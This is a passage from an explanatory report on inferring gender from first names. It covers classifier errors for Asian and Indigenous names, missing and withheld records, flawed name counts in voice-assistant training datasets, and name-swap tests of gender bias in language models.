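The results suggest that the mistake was not widespread. Genderize.io's total error for Chinese runners was 26%, about half the error that surnames alone would give and lower than its 34% on the 9,800 census names. Outside China, it failed on about 175 of some 2,050 Asian runners, whereas looking up the 1,149 Japanese runners by surname would alone have produced more than 500 errors.

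The rule may still have worsened the results for smaller groups. The 50% error rate for Singapore is what would be expected if surnames had been submitted as given names. The rule may also have widened NamSor's lead in Asia, because NamSor received both parts of every name, so it had the given name even when it was in the wrong field. Anyone repeating the test should have a reader of Chinese and Japanese mark the surnames before submitting the data.

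### Countries left out and names left unlabelled

Some researchers exclude countries whose names they cannot classify. Nakajima and Mizuno tested their classifier on two international collections of names with known gender and required an AUC (the chance of ranking a random woman and a random man correctly) of at least 0.8 on both. Bangladesh, China, India and South Korea fell short on one collection, so the study of the world's researchers has no figures for these four countries, which include the world's two most populous.

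Nakajima and Mizuno kept 58 countries, but problems remained. They assigned a gender to about 73% of the eligible authors overall but to only 45.8% in Iraq. They warn that the labelled authors may not be typical of authors in countries like Iraq. They also took the first word of every full name as the first name, including for Japan.

The supplement to *The Legibility Gap* measures how often gender-guesser, the program with a hand-checked list, assigns a gender to the names of 4.5 million scientists who published between 1940 and 2022. It uses a second program, Ethnea, to sort the names by cultural origin. Gender-guesser assigned a gender to about 90% of Italian, English, German and Nordic names, but only about 10% of Thai, Indonesian, Korean and Chinese names.

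These percentages measure coverage. The share of correct labels is unknown because the data do not include the scientists' actual gender. The 90% also includes names that gender-guesser labels only "mostly" male or female. The supplement combines "androgynous" and "unknown" names into one "gender-blind" group, although a name missing from the list may be strongly gendered.

*The Legibility Gap* attributes the pattern to cues that disappear when people write names in English. That explanation fits Chinese but not Indonesian, which already uses the Latin alphabet. Most of the Indonesian names came back as "unknown", meaning they were missing from the list.

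The supplement reports the same analysis with three other sources of gender labels, including Genderize.io and the consensus method of Van Buskirk and colleagues, and the pattern is much the same. One short list is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, but all four sources could lack the same names. We would need birth or census records from Indonesia and Thailand to tell whether names from those countries are neutral or just unlisted.

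## Indigenous names in official records

Indigenous peoples are usually a minority in the country that keeps the records, so a national name list can be long and accurate and still contain little data on their names. Error rates by country can hide this gap. The marathon test by Sebo and colleagues, for example, sorted runners by nationality, so a Māori runner counted as a New Zealander and a Navajo runner as an American.

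Indigenous peoples also have no common way of naming. Exner (2007) notes in *North American Indians* that the continent has hundreds of distinct societies, each with its own naming rules. The Lakota, for example, rarely mention the names of the dead, while the Hopi and Tlingit have no such prohibition.

### How three peoples give names

Inuit names pass from one generation to the next without regard for gender, according to Alia's *Inuit Women and the Politics of Naming in Nunavut* (1994), which draws on ten years of conversations in Canada's eastern Arctic. A baby receives the *atiq*, or soul-name, of an older relative, who has usually died. Until puberty, the child's clothes and behaviour, and the words relatives use for the child, often follow the namesake rather than the child's sex. In an example Alia takes from the writer Hugh Brody, a man who names his baby daughter after his grandfather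 calls her "grandfather", and she may call him "grandson". An Inuit writer in the Inuit Art Foundation's *Atiq (Naming Your Soul)*, a series of stories about names, recalls much older people calling her *Anaana*, "mother".

Up Here, a magazine about northern Canada, also reports that when a child fell ill, families took it as a sign that the child was rejecting the name, so they chose another. None of this necessarily holds for Inuit elsewhere. In Greenland, Pipaluk was one of the most popular girls' names of the 1990s.

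Some Māori names mark gender. In *The Maori Race* (1904), the settler scholar Edward Tregear reports that names beginning with Hine or Pare belonged to women and those beginning with Tu or Tama generally to men. Other names had no such marker, and adults often took new names. Tregear mentions a man who called himself Te Whare Kohuru, "The House of Murder", after someone killed his father at home. Middleton (2022), a Māori lecturer of the Ngāti Māhanga people, likewise writes that ancestors had a single name and often replaced it to mark a change in their lives. Today, parents give some Māori names to both girls and boys, such as Manaia, Kahurangi and Manawa, which are in both top-20 lists in Te Ao Māori News' *Most popular Māori baby names in 2015* (2016).

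The Diné (Navajo) have names that mark gender but may never appear in official records. In Cultural Survival's *Facing the Legacy of the Boarding Schools*, Eulynda Toledo-Benalli gives her Navajo name as Nídeezbaa' and says that all Diné women have "warrior women names". She calls "Eulynda Toledo-Benalli" her Western name. The University of New Mexico's short reference entry *war name* describes such names as secret and used only in ceremonies and in times of danger. Toledo-Benalli published hers, so the rule may be looser than the entry suggests. A list of the names on government forms could omit all of these gender-marking names even if it included every Diné woman.

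### Names missing from the list

Emma Vitz, a statistics graduate writing for Te Pūnaha Matatini, a New Zealand research centre, built a program to find women among the country's scientists and graduates. Vitz started from the 100 most common names for girls and for boys born in New Zealand in each year since 1954. The list had no Māori names, although 15% of New Zealanders identified as Māori in the 2013 census. Vitz presumes that the Māori population is too small for its names to reach the top 100.

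To fill the gap, Vitz added the top 20 Māori names for girls and boys from several years, which brought Māori names to 9% of the training data. The program guessed gender from the end of each name, which works fairly well for English names because men's names mostly end in a consonant and women's in a vowel. But nearly all Māori names end in a vowel, including men's names such as Tane and Nikau.

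The program was right for about 75% of European names and 69% of Māori names. The Māori test set had only 23 names, 17 of them women's. The program got 15 of the women's names right but only one of the six men's names. Answering "female" every time would have done better, with 17 of the 23 right, or 74%. Adding Māori names to the data did not help much because the program had already learned from the other 91% that a final vowel means a woman's name.

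A longer list would help with names that recur, but some peoples avoid repeating names. Gautam and colleagues cite the Chuukese of Micronesia, who traditionally give every child a unique name. A list of existing Chuukese names would therefore not include the next child's name.

### The official list of Māori names

New Zealand now has an official list that Māori reviewers check. The Department of Internal Affairs, which registers births, has published the top Māori baby names since 2013. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Favourite Māori baby names in Aotearoa revealed* (2026) explains how staff compile it:

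1. They extract first and middle names that use only the letters of the Māori alphabet and end in a vowel.
2. They keep names that appear in an authoritative Māori dictionary. They also consider names that parents wrote with a macron, the bar that marks a long vowel.
3. They remove names with several origins if the name would drop out of the top ranks without its non-Māori uses.
4. A group of *kaumātua* (elders) and the Māori Language Commission review the result.

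The department also counts Ariki, Āriki, Te Ariki and three other spellings as one name. A program that looked up only "Ariki" in the original registrations would miss many of the children given that name.

This is far better evidence about Māori names than a national top 100, but it has drawbacks for inferring gender. It counts first and middle names together, so a boy registered as James Wiremu would count towards Wiremu. It also covers names in the Māori language, which are not the same as the names of Māori people. Middleton notes that Māori families named babies Tunis, Alamein, Medenine, Faenza and Cassino after Second World War battle sites. The department's first step would exclude all five because of the letters they contain.

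The department did not design the list to guess gender and gives no accuracy figure for that use. To measure its accuracy, a researcher would have to test it on far more than 23 Māori people who had stated their gender.

### How small counts mislead

Even popular Māori names have few bearers. According to Scoop's *New Zealand’s most popular baby names in 2018*, the 20th most popular Māori girls' name that year, Ataahua, went to 14 babies, and the 20th boys' name, Tama, to 13.

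The Social Security Administration withholds counts below five, which can remove one sex from the published data for a rare name. If parents give a name to six boys and four girls every year, the published file shows six boys and no girls. After 20 years the file has 120 boys and still no girls, so the female share is 0 when it should be 0.4.

Short rankings can also hide a name's use by the other gender. Kahurangi ranked fourth for boys in 2026, with 74 babies, but was not in the girls' top ten, where the tenth name had 51. Up to 51 girls could have received it, so its female share could be anywhere from 0 to 41%. A name list built from these two tables would classify Kahurangi as a boy's name, although it ranked 14th for girls in 2015.

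A complete record can mislead too, if it is short. Suppose a list has nine boys and one girl under a name, a male share of 90%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to find the range of true shares that fits a small sample, has these limits:

(m + z²/2n ± z √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here m is the observed male share, n is the number of records, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With m = 0.9 and n = 10, the limits are (1.092 ± 0.267) / 1.384, or about 60% and 98%, so the name could be almost exclusively male or not far from evenly split.

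When every record is male, the lower limit simplifies to n / (n + 3.84). Ten boys and no girls give a lower limit of 72%. It takes 73 boys and no girls for the lower limit to exceed 95%, the usual cut-off for labelling people. Only seven of the 20 entries in the department's 2026 tables have that many babies, and the other sex may also use those names. Combining several years of records would help if the use of the name is stable.

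The interval allows for chance but not for missing data. For the invented name with 120 boys in total and four withheld girls a year, it runs from 97% to 100% male, but the true male share is 60%. Adding more years of the same file narrows the interval without correcting the error.

Rare names can also look gendered when they are not. If Inuit families pass on names without regard for gender, each bearer of a name is about equally likely to be female or male. By chance, about 25% of names with three bearers (2 × 0.5³) and 6% of names with five would still belong to one sex only. A list of rare Inuit names would therefore include many that seem strictly male or female.

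### Names from missions and schools

Many records contain a name that someone else chose. *Ko wai tō ingoa?*, a doctoral thesis on Māori names (Seed-Pihama, 2017), describes how missionaries gave Māori biblical or English names at baptism, or let them choose from a narrow range. It quotes Therese Ford, whose ancestor Awarau ("many rivers") became Rawiri Awarau at his baptism and later, with encouragement from missionaries, David Rivers. The family used the surname Rivers for more than 100 years. Some baptismal registers give the earlier name and others leave it out, so a researcher may be unable to tell that a man recorded as David was once called Awarau.

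A History Workshop contributor born when Inuit in the Canadian Arctic still named babies in the traditional way recalls that the minister would give the child a new name at baptism. The government later assigned numbers to Inuit, who carried them on discs, and in 1970 it sent Abraham Okpik to interview more than 12,000 people so that they could have surnames. Alia found birth certificates with wrong names, wrong dates and nonexistent family relationships. One pair of twins had birth dates several years apart, so a birth-name file would list them under different years. Project Naming, which the contributor has worked on, puts people's own names back into archival records.

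Alia also warns against assuming that all Inuit resented the numbers. Many people told Alia they preferred the discs to the government's other measures, because the discs interfered less with Inuit naming.

The US government opened the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania in 1879 to separate Native American children from their communities and assimilate them. Elliott (2019), in *Names Tell a Story*, traces how staff replaced the children's names with English ones and how former students later reclaimed or adapted their own. The same person could therefore have one name in a school file and another in a later census.

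Official forms also assume that a person has one name at a time. The Lakota leader Sitting Bull was named Jumping Badger at birth and had a childhood name meaning "slow," as Exner recounts. The Lakota writer Severt Young Bear also has the name Hehaka Luzahan, or Swift Elk, which people use when a request carries formal duties. Among the related Dakota, according to AccessGenealogy's *Dakota Indian Names and Writing*, a reprint of an old account by an outsider, parents had five birth-order names for sons and five for daughters. An eldest son was called Chaske and an eldest daughter Wenonah until relatives or friends gave them other names. If the account is right, a register of Dakota babies would list strongly gendered names that many adults no longer used.

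Imposed names can make a gender-inference program seem more accurate than it is. Any English-language list will correctly label David Rivers a man, but it won't include Awarau. A program may score well on an Indigenous population because many of the people in it have European names. It will do worst on those who kept or recovered their Indigenous names, such as the Māori leaders Tāwhiao and Tītokowaru, who gave up the baptismal names Matutaera (Methuselah) and Hohepa (Joseph).

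Some introduced names are now Māori names in their own right. Parents gave Rawiri, the Māori form of David, to 62 boys in the 2026 count. Seed-Pihama's family gave a son the middle name Hēmi, from James, to honour the men who had carried it. Seed-Pihama still finds the name problematic. A list of names cannot show whether a missionary or a grandparent chose a name.

### Two-Spirit people and two-sex records

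Two-Spirit is an English umbrella term that Indigenous activists adopted at a gathering in Winnipeg in 1990. Indigenous people in North America use it for a range of identities and community roles outside European ideas of man and woman. Many nations have their own words for these identities and roles. Some Two-Spirit people also describe themselves as women or men. In New Zealand, *takatāpui* is a Māori term for people of diverse genders and sexualities.

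A birth-name list has only two sex categories, and an adult records the baby's sex long before the child can express a gender identity. Every Two-Spirit person in the list therefore appears as female or male.

Adding a "neutral" category to a gender-inference program does not identify takatāpui or Two-Spirit people, because "neutral" describes how often parents give a name to girls and to boys. Parents give Manaia to both, but that does not make any particular Manaia takatāpui, and a Two-Spirit person may well be called John. An Inuit girl whose family calls her "grandfather" is not Two-Spirit for that reason, since the word refers to her namesake. The only way to learn whether someone is Two-Spirit is to ask, using a question that allows that answer.

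### When "gender-neutral" is a fair description

The records support the gender-neutral label for Manaia. The 2026 tables list 59 girls and 53 boys, a female share of 53% with an interval of about 43% to 62%. This is well inside the 10% to 90% band that some researchers use to define a neutral name. Te Ao Māori News' *Most popular Māori baby names for 2021* (2022) reported an even split for 2021.

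A name that is missing from the list, has its data for one sex withheld or disappeared at baptism should not be called gender-neutral. That label describes how people use the name, which a gap in the records can't show, and it can be false. Tregear translates the woman's name Hinemoa as "The young lady in love", and anyone who knows Māori names can tell from its first four letters that it is female. "Unlisted" is the accurate label, and a study should report, where known, which communities the people with unlisted names belong to.

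Inuit names need even more care. The evidence that they pass between girls and boys comes from Inuit people, and a table of counts could at most be consistent with their accounts. "Neutral" also describes these names poorly, because a baby girl named after a man may be regarded as someone's grandfather.

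## Counting gendered names in a text dataset

Researchers also use name lists to measure how often a body of text mentions women and men. This matters for the text that companies use to train voice assistants, which may pick up its imbalances. When labelling people from a list of authors, a program is given only names, but in other text it also has to work out which words are names. In conversation, for example, "great" is nearly always an adjective, although some American parents have named a son Great.

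In *Transcending the "Male Code"*, Seaborn, Chandra and Fabre (2023) examined whether two datasets for training virtual assistants treat men as the norm. They counted pronouns, gendered words such as "policeman", and first names. The first dataset, MASSIVE, was released in 2022 and contains short commands in 51 languages, intended for assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The researchers used the English part, which has about 114,000 words. The second, ReDial, dates from 2018 and contains 11,348 conversations in which online workers recommended films to each other, with about 1.37 million words in total.

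### Tracing the dictionary to its source

Seaborn and colleagues describe the name dictionary, which has 22,609 entries, as US census data for 1879 to 2019. They took it from *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020), a Facebook study that trained programs to detect gendered text.

The names come from Social Security card applications, and a footnote by Dinan and colleagues links to the government's page of baby names. The copy on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face, *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (2020), loads one file for each birth year from 1880 to 2018. Each row has a name, M or F, and a count.

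Seaborn and colleagues report a dictionary of 22,609 names, but Hu and colleagues found 98,400 different names in the same years of Social Security data. Seaborn and colleagues do not explain how they shortened the list, so a reader can't tell which names are missing.

The original files also have no neutral category. Seaborn and colleagues call a name neutral if the records include at least one man and one woman with that name, which is the loosest rule in use. They acknowledge that names are an unreliable guide to gender, including for Two-Spirit people.

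Dinan and colleagues used the names to infer the gender of film characters in a collection of subtitles. One of their clues was how often American parents gave a character's name to girls and to boys. They already knew which words were characters' names, whereas Seaborn and colleagues searched for the same names among all the words of a text, without knowing whether a given word was being used as a name.

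### The counts

The table shows how many times names of each type occur. Seaborn and colleagues had already left out Alexa, Siri and Olly, which are names of assistants.

| Dataset | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Masculine names per feminine name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MASSIVE | 3,328 (35%) | 3,554 (37%) | 2,618 (28%) | 0.94 |
| ReDial | 49,909 (55%) | 15,528 (17%) | 24,748 (27%) | 3.21 |

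The paper's overall row for ReDial gives the last two counts in the opposite order from the one used here. The order here is correct because the feminine counts for the training and test portions, 13,846 and 1,682, add up to 15,528. The paper's text also gives this order. Copying the overall row would lower the ratio of masculine to feminine names from 3.2 to 2.0.

Seaborn and colleagues conclude that MASSIVE leans feminine and ReDial leans masculine. The MASSIVE result is statistically significant (p = .006), but the test treats every mention as an independent choice between a man's and a woman's name. Mentions in real text are not independent, because people repeat a name or answer the same prompt in similar ways. If the 6,882 gendered mentions carried only as much information as 3,441 independent ones, the p-value would rise to about .054.

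A larger problem is that the counts are far too high, so many of the "names" must be ordinary words. The three MASSIVE counts add up to 9,500, or about one word in twelve. The dataset has just over a million commands in 51 languages, so the English part should have about 20,000. That is nearly one name for every two commands, many of which are requests like "what time are the hockey games tonight". The same commands contain only 121 masculine and feminine pronouns.

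### Ordinary words that are also names

The word "great" accounts for 14,330 of the 49,909 masculine names counted in ReDial, or 29%, while "Tom" occurs 439 times. Five boys named Great in a single year would be enough to put the name in the Social Security files. The dictionary lists it as masculine, so each time someone calls a film great, the masculine count goes up. "Awesome" is counted as a neutral name 1,604 times.

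Without "great", the masculine count falls to 35,579, and the ratio of masculine to feminine names falls from 3.2 to 2.3.

The corrected ratio is still unreliable, because "great" is only the most conspicuous error and happens to inflate the masculine count. Another part of the study found 3,028 uses of "hope" in ReDial, presumably in remarks like "I hope you enjoy it". If the dictionary lists Hope, a familiar girl's name, as feminine, removing those uses too would raise the ratio to about 2.8 (35,579 / 12,500). If it lists the name as neutral because a few boys have it, the ratio stays at 2.3. Correcting only the errors a researcher notices can therefore introduce a new bias.

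Pronouns offer a rough check on the name counts, since "he" and "she" are almost always gendered pronouns. ReDial has 3,501 masculine and 1,411 feminine pronouns, a ratio of 2.5. It therefore probably does mention men more often, though the published name counts exaggerate the difference. MASSIVE has more masculine than feminine pronouns (71 to 50), the reverse of its name counts, but these numbers are small and the difference is not quite significant.

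Seaborn and colleagues noticed the problem with "great" and "awesome" but left both words in the counts. They dealt with the same problem more thoroughly when they counted words that earlier researchers had rated as subtly masculine or feminine, such as "strong" and "love". ReDial at first seemed heavily feminine, with 14,910 feminine words to 1,787 masculine ones. Most of the feminine words were "love", "hope" and "kind", and "kind" was almost always part of a phrase like "what kind of music". The team then read the words in context and set aside 44 ambiguous terms, which they did not do for the names. This left 1,128 feminine words and 1,344 masculine ones, reversing the apparent bias.

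The reverse error also happens. One of the study's lists of gendered words includes "tom", presumably because a tom is a male animal, so all 439 uses of "Tom" count as masculine nouns, though most seem to refer to celebrities.

### Removing the ambiguous names

The simplest remedy is to drop rare names from the dictionary. A version of the four-country *Gender by Name* list on Hugging Face keeps only names with at least 100 records, which reduces the list from 133,910 names to 37,425. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018), which studies associations that programs learn from text, uses Social Security names with at least 1,000 records between 1938 and 2017. These names cover more than 99% of the people in the data. A minimum like this would probably remove Great while excluding few people, but it would keep Hope, Grace and Mark.

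The same study has a better method for surnames. It compares how common a surname is among people with how common the word is in text, and a classifier removes surnames for which the two frequencies differ too much. This should work for first names too. "Great" makes up about 1% of the words in ReDial, but hardly anyone is called Great, so the method would easily catch it. Hope would be harder to classify, and a name like Rose might be kept in one dataset and removed in another.

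Removing ambiguous names affects some groups more than others. *Unequal Representations* (2020), a study of race and gender bias in text, started with lists of typically Black and typically white first names and dropped those with another meaning. It dropped four of the 17 Black women's names (Diamond, Precious, Kenya and Ebony) but none from the other three lists, although Jay and Tanner are also ordinary words. An audit that removes every name with a second meaning can therefore miss a substantial share of the Black women in the text. It is better to keep such names and use the sentence to decide whether each occurrence is a name.

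### What neutral names do to the result

More than a quarter of the names in both datasets count as neutral, so the comparison of women and men leaves them out. Seaborn and colleagues point out that people may read neutral names as masculine, and Gardner and Brown-Schmidt's experiments found a modest tendency to do so. The table shows how much the comparison depends on the treatment of neutral names. All rows except the first leave out "great" in both datasets and "awesome" in ReDial.

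| Treatment of neutral names | MASSIVE, masculine / feminine | Ratio | ReDial, masculine / feminine | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out (published counts) | 3,328 / 3,554 | 0.94 | 49,909 / 15,528 | 3.21 |
| Left out | 3,309 / 3,554 | 0.93 | 35,579 / 15,528 | 2.29 |
| Half to each gender | 4,618 / 4,863 | 0.95 | 47,151 / 27,100 | 1.74 |
| All masculine | 5,927 / 3,554 | 1.67 | 58,723 / 15,528 | 3.78 |
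| All feminine | 3,309 / 6,172 | 0.54 | 35,579 / 38,672 | 0.92 |

In MASSIVE, the feminine lead disappears if readers assume that more than about 55% of the neutral names belong to men, so even a slight bias toward reading neutral names as male would reverse the result. The masculine lead in ReDial is much more robust. It would disappear only if readers assumed that fewer than about 7% of the neutral names belong to men.

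The last two rows are extremes. The true effect is hard to judge because clerical errors may have made names like John and Mary "neutral", though no reader would doubt their gender. Such errors may also help explain why neutral names make up 27% or 28% of the mentions but only 11% of the names in the Social Security files.

### Names that the dictionary lacks

The program searches the text for the dictionary's 22,609 entries and ignores every other word, so a name missing from the dictionary is not counted at all, even as neutral. Seaborn and colleagues report how many entries appeared in each dataset (843 in MASSIVE and 1,541 in ReDial), but this method cannot show how many names in the text were missing from the dictionary.

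The missing names are probably not random. The dictionary covers only American births, so the program may well skip the name when a film fan praises a Korean director or an Indian actor. The problem would be far worse in the other 50 languages of MASSIVE, where an American list is of little use.

*Harvesting Entities from the Web Using Unique Identifiers* could count its unrecognised names because every name came with an email address. To produce a similar figure for ordinary text, a program must find the names before it looks them up.

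Full names cause the opposite error. If both Samuel and Jackson are in the dictionary, one mention of Samuel Jackson counts as two names.

### Finding names in context

Named entity recognition software marks the words in a sentence that refer to people, places or organisations. It can avoid marking "great" in "that was a great movie" as a person. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), a benchmark for how language models handle pronouns, uses such software to find names in school maths problems. It keeps only problems with exactly one name, so it's clear whom a pronoun refers to, and then replaces the name with each of 11 pronouns.

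This software is also gender-biased. *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location* tested several recognisers on American baby names and found that they recognised a smaller share of female names than male names as people. If a recogniser finds 90% of men's names and 80% of women's, then in a text that mentions both equally often, 53% of the names it finds will be male. Dividing each count by its detection rate corrects this, but the rates have to come from a hand-checked sample of the same kind of text. Commands in MASSIVE, for example, are in lower case, so a recogniser cannot use capital letters to find names.

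A language model can also do this. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias in Gendered Language* (2024) uses one to find the words that refer to people, mainly in Spanish text, and then counts them by grammatical gender. Of the words it found, 5.8% can refer to someone of any gender, such as *persona* (person), which is grammatically feminine even when the person is a man. These words added 258 to the feminine count and 92 to the masculine count. Finding the people in a text and determining their gender are separate steps, and errors can occur in both.

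Some recent audits avoid names altogether. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) counted pronouns, titles and words such as "brother" and "aunt" in about 2.1 million examples used to train the language model OLMo 3. They found 2,412,130 feminine words, 7.7% more than the 2,239,724 masculine ones.

Both lists also include ordinary words, such as "miss" in the feminine list and "pop" in the masculine one, so Gadhia and colleagues call their counts an upper bound. This holds for each total but not for the difference between them. The feminine surplus is about 172,000 words, and it would vanish if the feminine list had that many more false matches than the masculine one. That would take about one extra false match for every twelve training examples, which is a lot, but "miss" is a common verb.

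Gadhia and colleagues also used a classifier to infer from the surrounding text whether each mention of an occupation refers to a man or a woman. For most of the 15 occupations they studied, the mentions were mostly of men. The same data can therefore have more feminine words overall and still describe mostly male engineers, so auditors should specify which of these they measure.

### Checking the result

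Once the program has found the names, it can look them up and sort them into feminine, masculine, neutral and unlisted. A study should report all four counts. It should also report how many different names there are, because a single celebrity can account for hundreds of mentions.

The next step is to repeat the count under several rules. The ambiguity score in *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* makes this easy, because it puts the rules on one scale:

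ambiguity score = 100 − the difference between the percentages of females and males

A name scores 0 if only one sex has it and 100 if it is split evenly. Labelling only names that score 0 counts the most names as neutral. A limit of 10 gives the 95% rule, a limit of 20 requires a 90% majority, and a limit of 50 requires a 75% majority. If the feminine lead in MASSIVE appeared at only some of these limits, it would be sensible to conclude that the dataset is roughly balanced.

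Researchers can also check a result by repeating the analysis with a different word list. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) does this with a list that contains only first names. With only about 100 common women's names, the list avoids oddities like Great. But it includes names that are also ordinary words, such as Rose, Grace, Amber, Mark and Frank, and it counts Jean and Andrea as women's names and Jordan as a man's. If both lists share mistakes like these, their agreement doesn't show that the result is accurate.

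Reading a sample by hand is the most useful check and one of the quickest. Since 29% of ReDial's masculine matches are "great", a random sample of ten would include the word at least once about 97% of the time. Sorting the matches by frequency would reveal it even faster.

A larger sample can also correct the totals. Suppose a researcher reads 200 of ReDial's masculine matches and finds that 90 of them, or 45%, are people's names. The 95% interval is about 38% to 52%, so between about 19,000 and 26,000 of the 49,909 masculine matches would be names. The feminine and neutral matches need their own samples because their error rates may differ. None of these samples would reveal names that the program missed, so the researcher should also mark every name in some complete conversations.

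Classifiers also need testing. Gadhia and colleagues used a program to identify the gender of characters in generated stories, and tested it on 9,600 stories whose prompts had specified the gender. The program agreed with the prompt for 90.5% of the stories, gave the opposite gender for 5.5% and found no gender in the other 4.0%.

Finally, researchers should publish the count for every matched word so that others can check the totals. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) reports that 42.8% of the pronouns in GAP, a set of Wikipedia passages for testing whether software can tell whom a pronoun refers to, are feminine and 48.5% are masculine. But the paper's figures for the individual pronouns add up to 50.1% feminine and 49.9% masculine, which suggests that the totals are wrong and that GAP is almost evenly balanced.

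## Using names as gender signals in tests of language models

To find out how a language model treats women and men, researchers give it the same text twice, changing only the name, and compare the answers. Counting the names in the model's training text does not show this. Names work better for this purpose than for labelling real people, because the person in the text is invented and only the gender the model associates with the name matters.

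The method of varying names to test for bias comes from labour economics. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that fictitious job applications with names like Emily and Greg got 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha and Jamal. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which sometimes stores its user's name. They replayed real requests under different names and looked for harmful stereotypes in the answers.

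Chance complicates the comparison, because a model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose users ask for "ECE" projects, and half the answers are about early childhood education and half about electrical engineering, whatever the user's name. In 25% of pairs, the woman will get the education answer and the man the engineering one, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25% it will be the other way round. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculate

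net rate = share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype − share that reverse it

which is zero in this example. GPT-4o judged the pairs, and its ratings for gender correlated at 0.86 with those of human raters. Across random requests the net rate was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest for open-ended tasks, and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories.

### The hiring experiment

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* appeared in 2026 but is based on a 2024 master's thesis, so it covers old models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2). The researchers used 120 real, anonymised résumés, five from each of 24 fields. They told the model it was a hiring manager, gave it a name and a résumé, and asked either how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 10, whether to hire them, or what annual pay to offer.

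The researchers ran the test with two sets of names. The first has the 25 most popular boys' names and the 25 most popular girls' names of the 2000s, so the name alone implies the gender. The second has the study's 25 neutral names, each followed in turn by "(she/her)", "(he/him)" and "(they/them)", so the pronouns state the gender. Each question came in four versions: plain, with a request for reasons, with a statement about diversity and fairness, and with both. This gave about 180,000 answers per model (125 name entries × 120 résumés × 3 questions × 4 versions), except for GPT-4, which received only the second set to save money.

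Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and they generally got higher qualification ratings. Candidates with "they/them" pronouns usually got the highest ratings but had no consistent advantage in hiring. Every model except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women less pay on average.

The hiring average hides large differences between models. With the gendered names and the plain question, the gap was statistically significant for only two of six models, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The most striking pay figure, 89 cents for women per dollar for men, overstates the pay gap. It comes from Mistral's offers in one field, consulting, with one version of the question. There were about 1,250 such combinations of model, name set, version and field, each based on five résumés, so the most extreme one was bound to look large. Across all fields,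 the gap was under 3 cents.

The study's bias score has a more basic problem. For two genders it is

bias = 1 − p-value

where the p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model treated both genders alike. The researchers expected an unbiased model to have a p-value near 1 and therefore a score near 0. But when there is no real difference, p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so an unbiased model would score about 0.5 on average. A tiny but real difference would score close to 1 if the test were large enough. The study used this score to conclude that neither the request for reasons nor the fairness statement reliably reduced bias. Comparing the size of the gaps would have been a better test. The request for reasons did have one clear effect, which was to make the models hire 15% to 40% fewer candidates.

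### What else a name signals

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely indicates only one attribute. Swapping a man's name for a woman's can therefore change several things at once.

First names signal age as well as gender. Eloundou and colleagues used the 15 most common names for each sex among Americans born from 1960 to 2023. Twelve of their men's names are also on the hiring study's list, but only five of their women's names are. Popular names change faster for girls than for boys. A James could be 25 or 65, while a Madison was almost certainly born after the mid-1980s. Replacing James with Madison on a résumé therefore makes the candidate a woman and probably a younger one, so the hiring experiment can't show which change the model responded to.

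The neutral names avoid this problem. Marion and Francis suggest an older person than Peyton does, but each name appears with all three sets of pronouns, so the age signal is the same for every gender. Listing pronouns may itself be a signal, since not everyone puts them on a résumé.

Race is the best-studied confound. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) handles it by creating four versions of each candidate: a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. It gives women and men in the same racial group the same surname, so that only their first names differ. Names also correlate with class, because parents' income and education influence the names they choose.

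Some differences in how language models treat names come from how the names are split into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. A rare name usually breaks into more tokens than a common one. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) found that both the number of tokens and the group associated with a name affect how models treat it. Names associated with minorities are often rarer in the training text, so what looks like racial bias may partly be an effect of rarity.

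*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) tests whether unfamiliarity could explain the effects of names in search software that compares texts token by token. Of its 60 names, 44 split into several tokens. The study includes pairs of about equally common names and also replaces Emily with invented strings such as Zephyrox. If Zephyrox changes the result as much as Lakisha does, the cause may be unfamiliarity. This control is imperfect because Zephyrox is not recognisable as a name.

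Using closely related names reduces several confounds. Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, changed Dominic Reyes to Dominique Reyes and switched the pronouns. Fourteen models rated the likeability of six invented employees from 1 to 7. The original profiles averaged 4.22 and the gender-swapped ones 4.21.

That comparison cannot show whether the models favour one gender, because the original profiles were balanced between men and women, and so were the swapped ones. If every model gave women an extra half point, both averages would rise by the same amount. The study's second, more informative test paired one neutral name, Alex Wilson, with "he", "she" or "they" pronouns and found no significant difference.

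### Whether models read neutral names as neutral

Mahmud and colleagues and *ProText* treat Alex as a neutral name, but *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), a test of how models handle pronouns, describes it as traditionally masculine. A test depends on which gender, if any, the model associates with the name.

In a 2024 study, You and colleagues tested how well five language models could sort first names into male, female and neutral. They took the names from birth records in the United States, the Canadian province of Alberta and France, sampling equal numbers from each group for each year. For comparison, they also trained BERT, an older and much smaller model, on names labelled by the same rule. The table shows the percentage of names each model labelled correctly.

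| Model | Male, US | Female, US | Neutral, US | Neutral, US, with birth year | Neutral, France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.6 | 96.7 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 | 91.5 |
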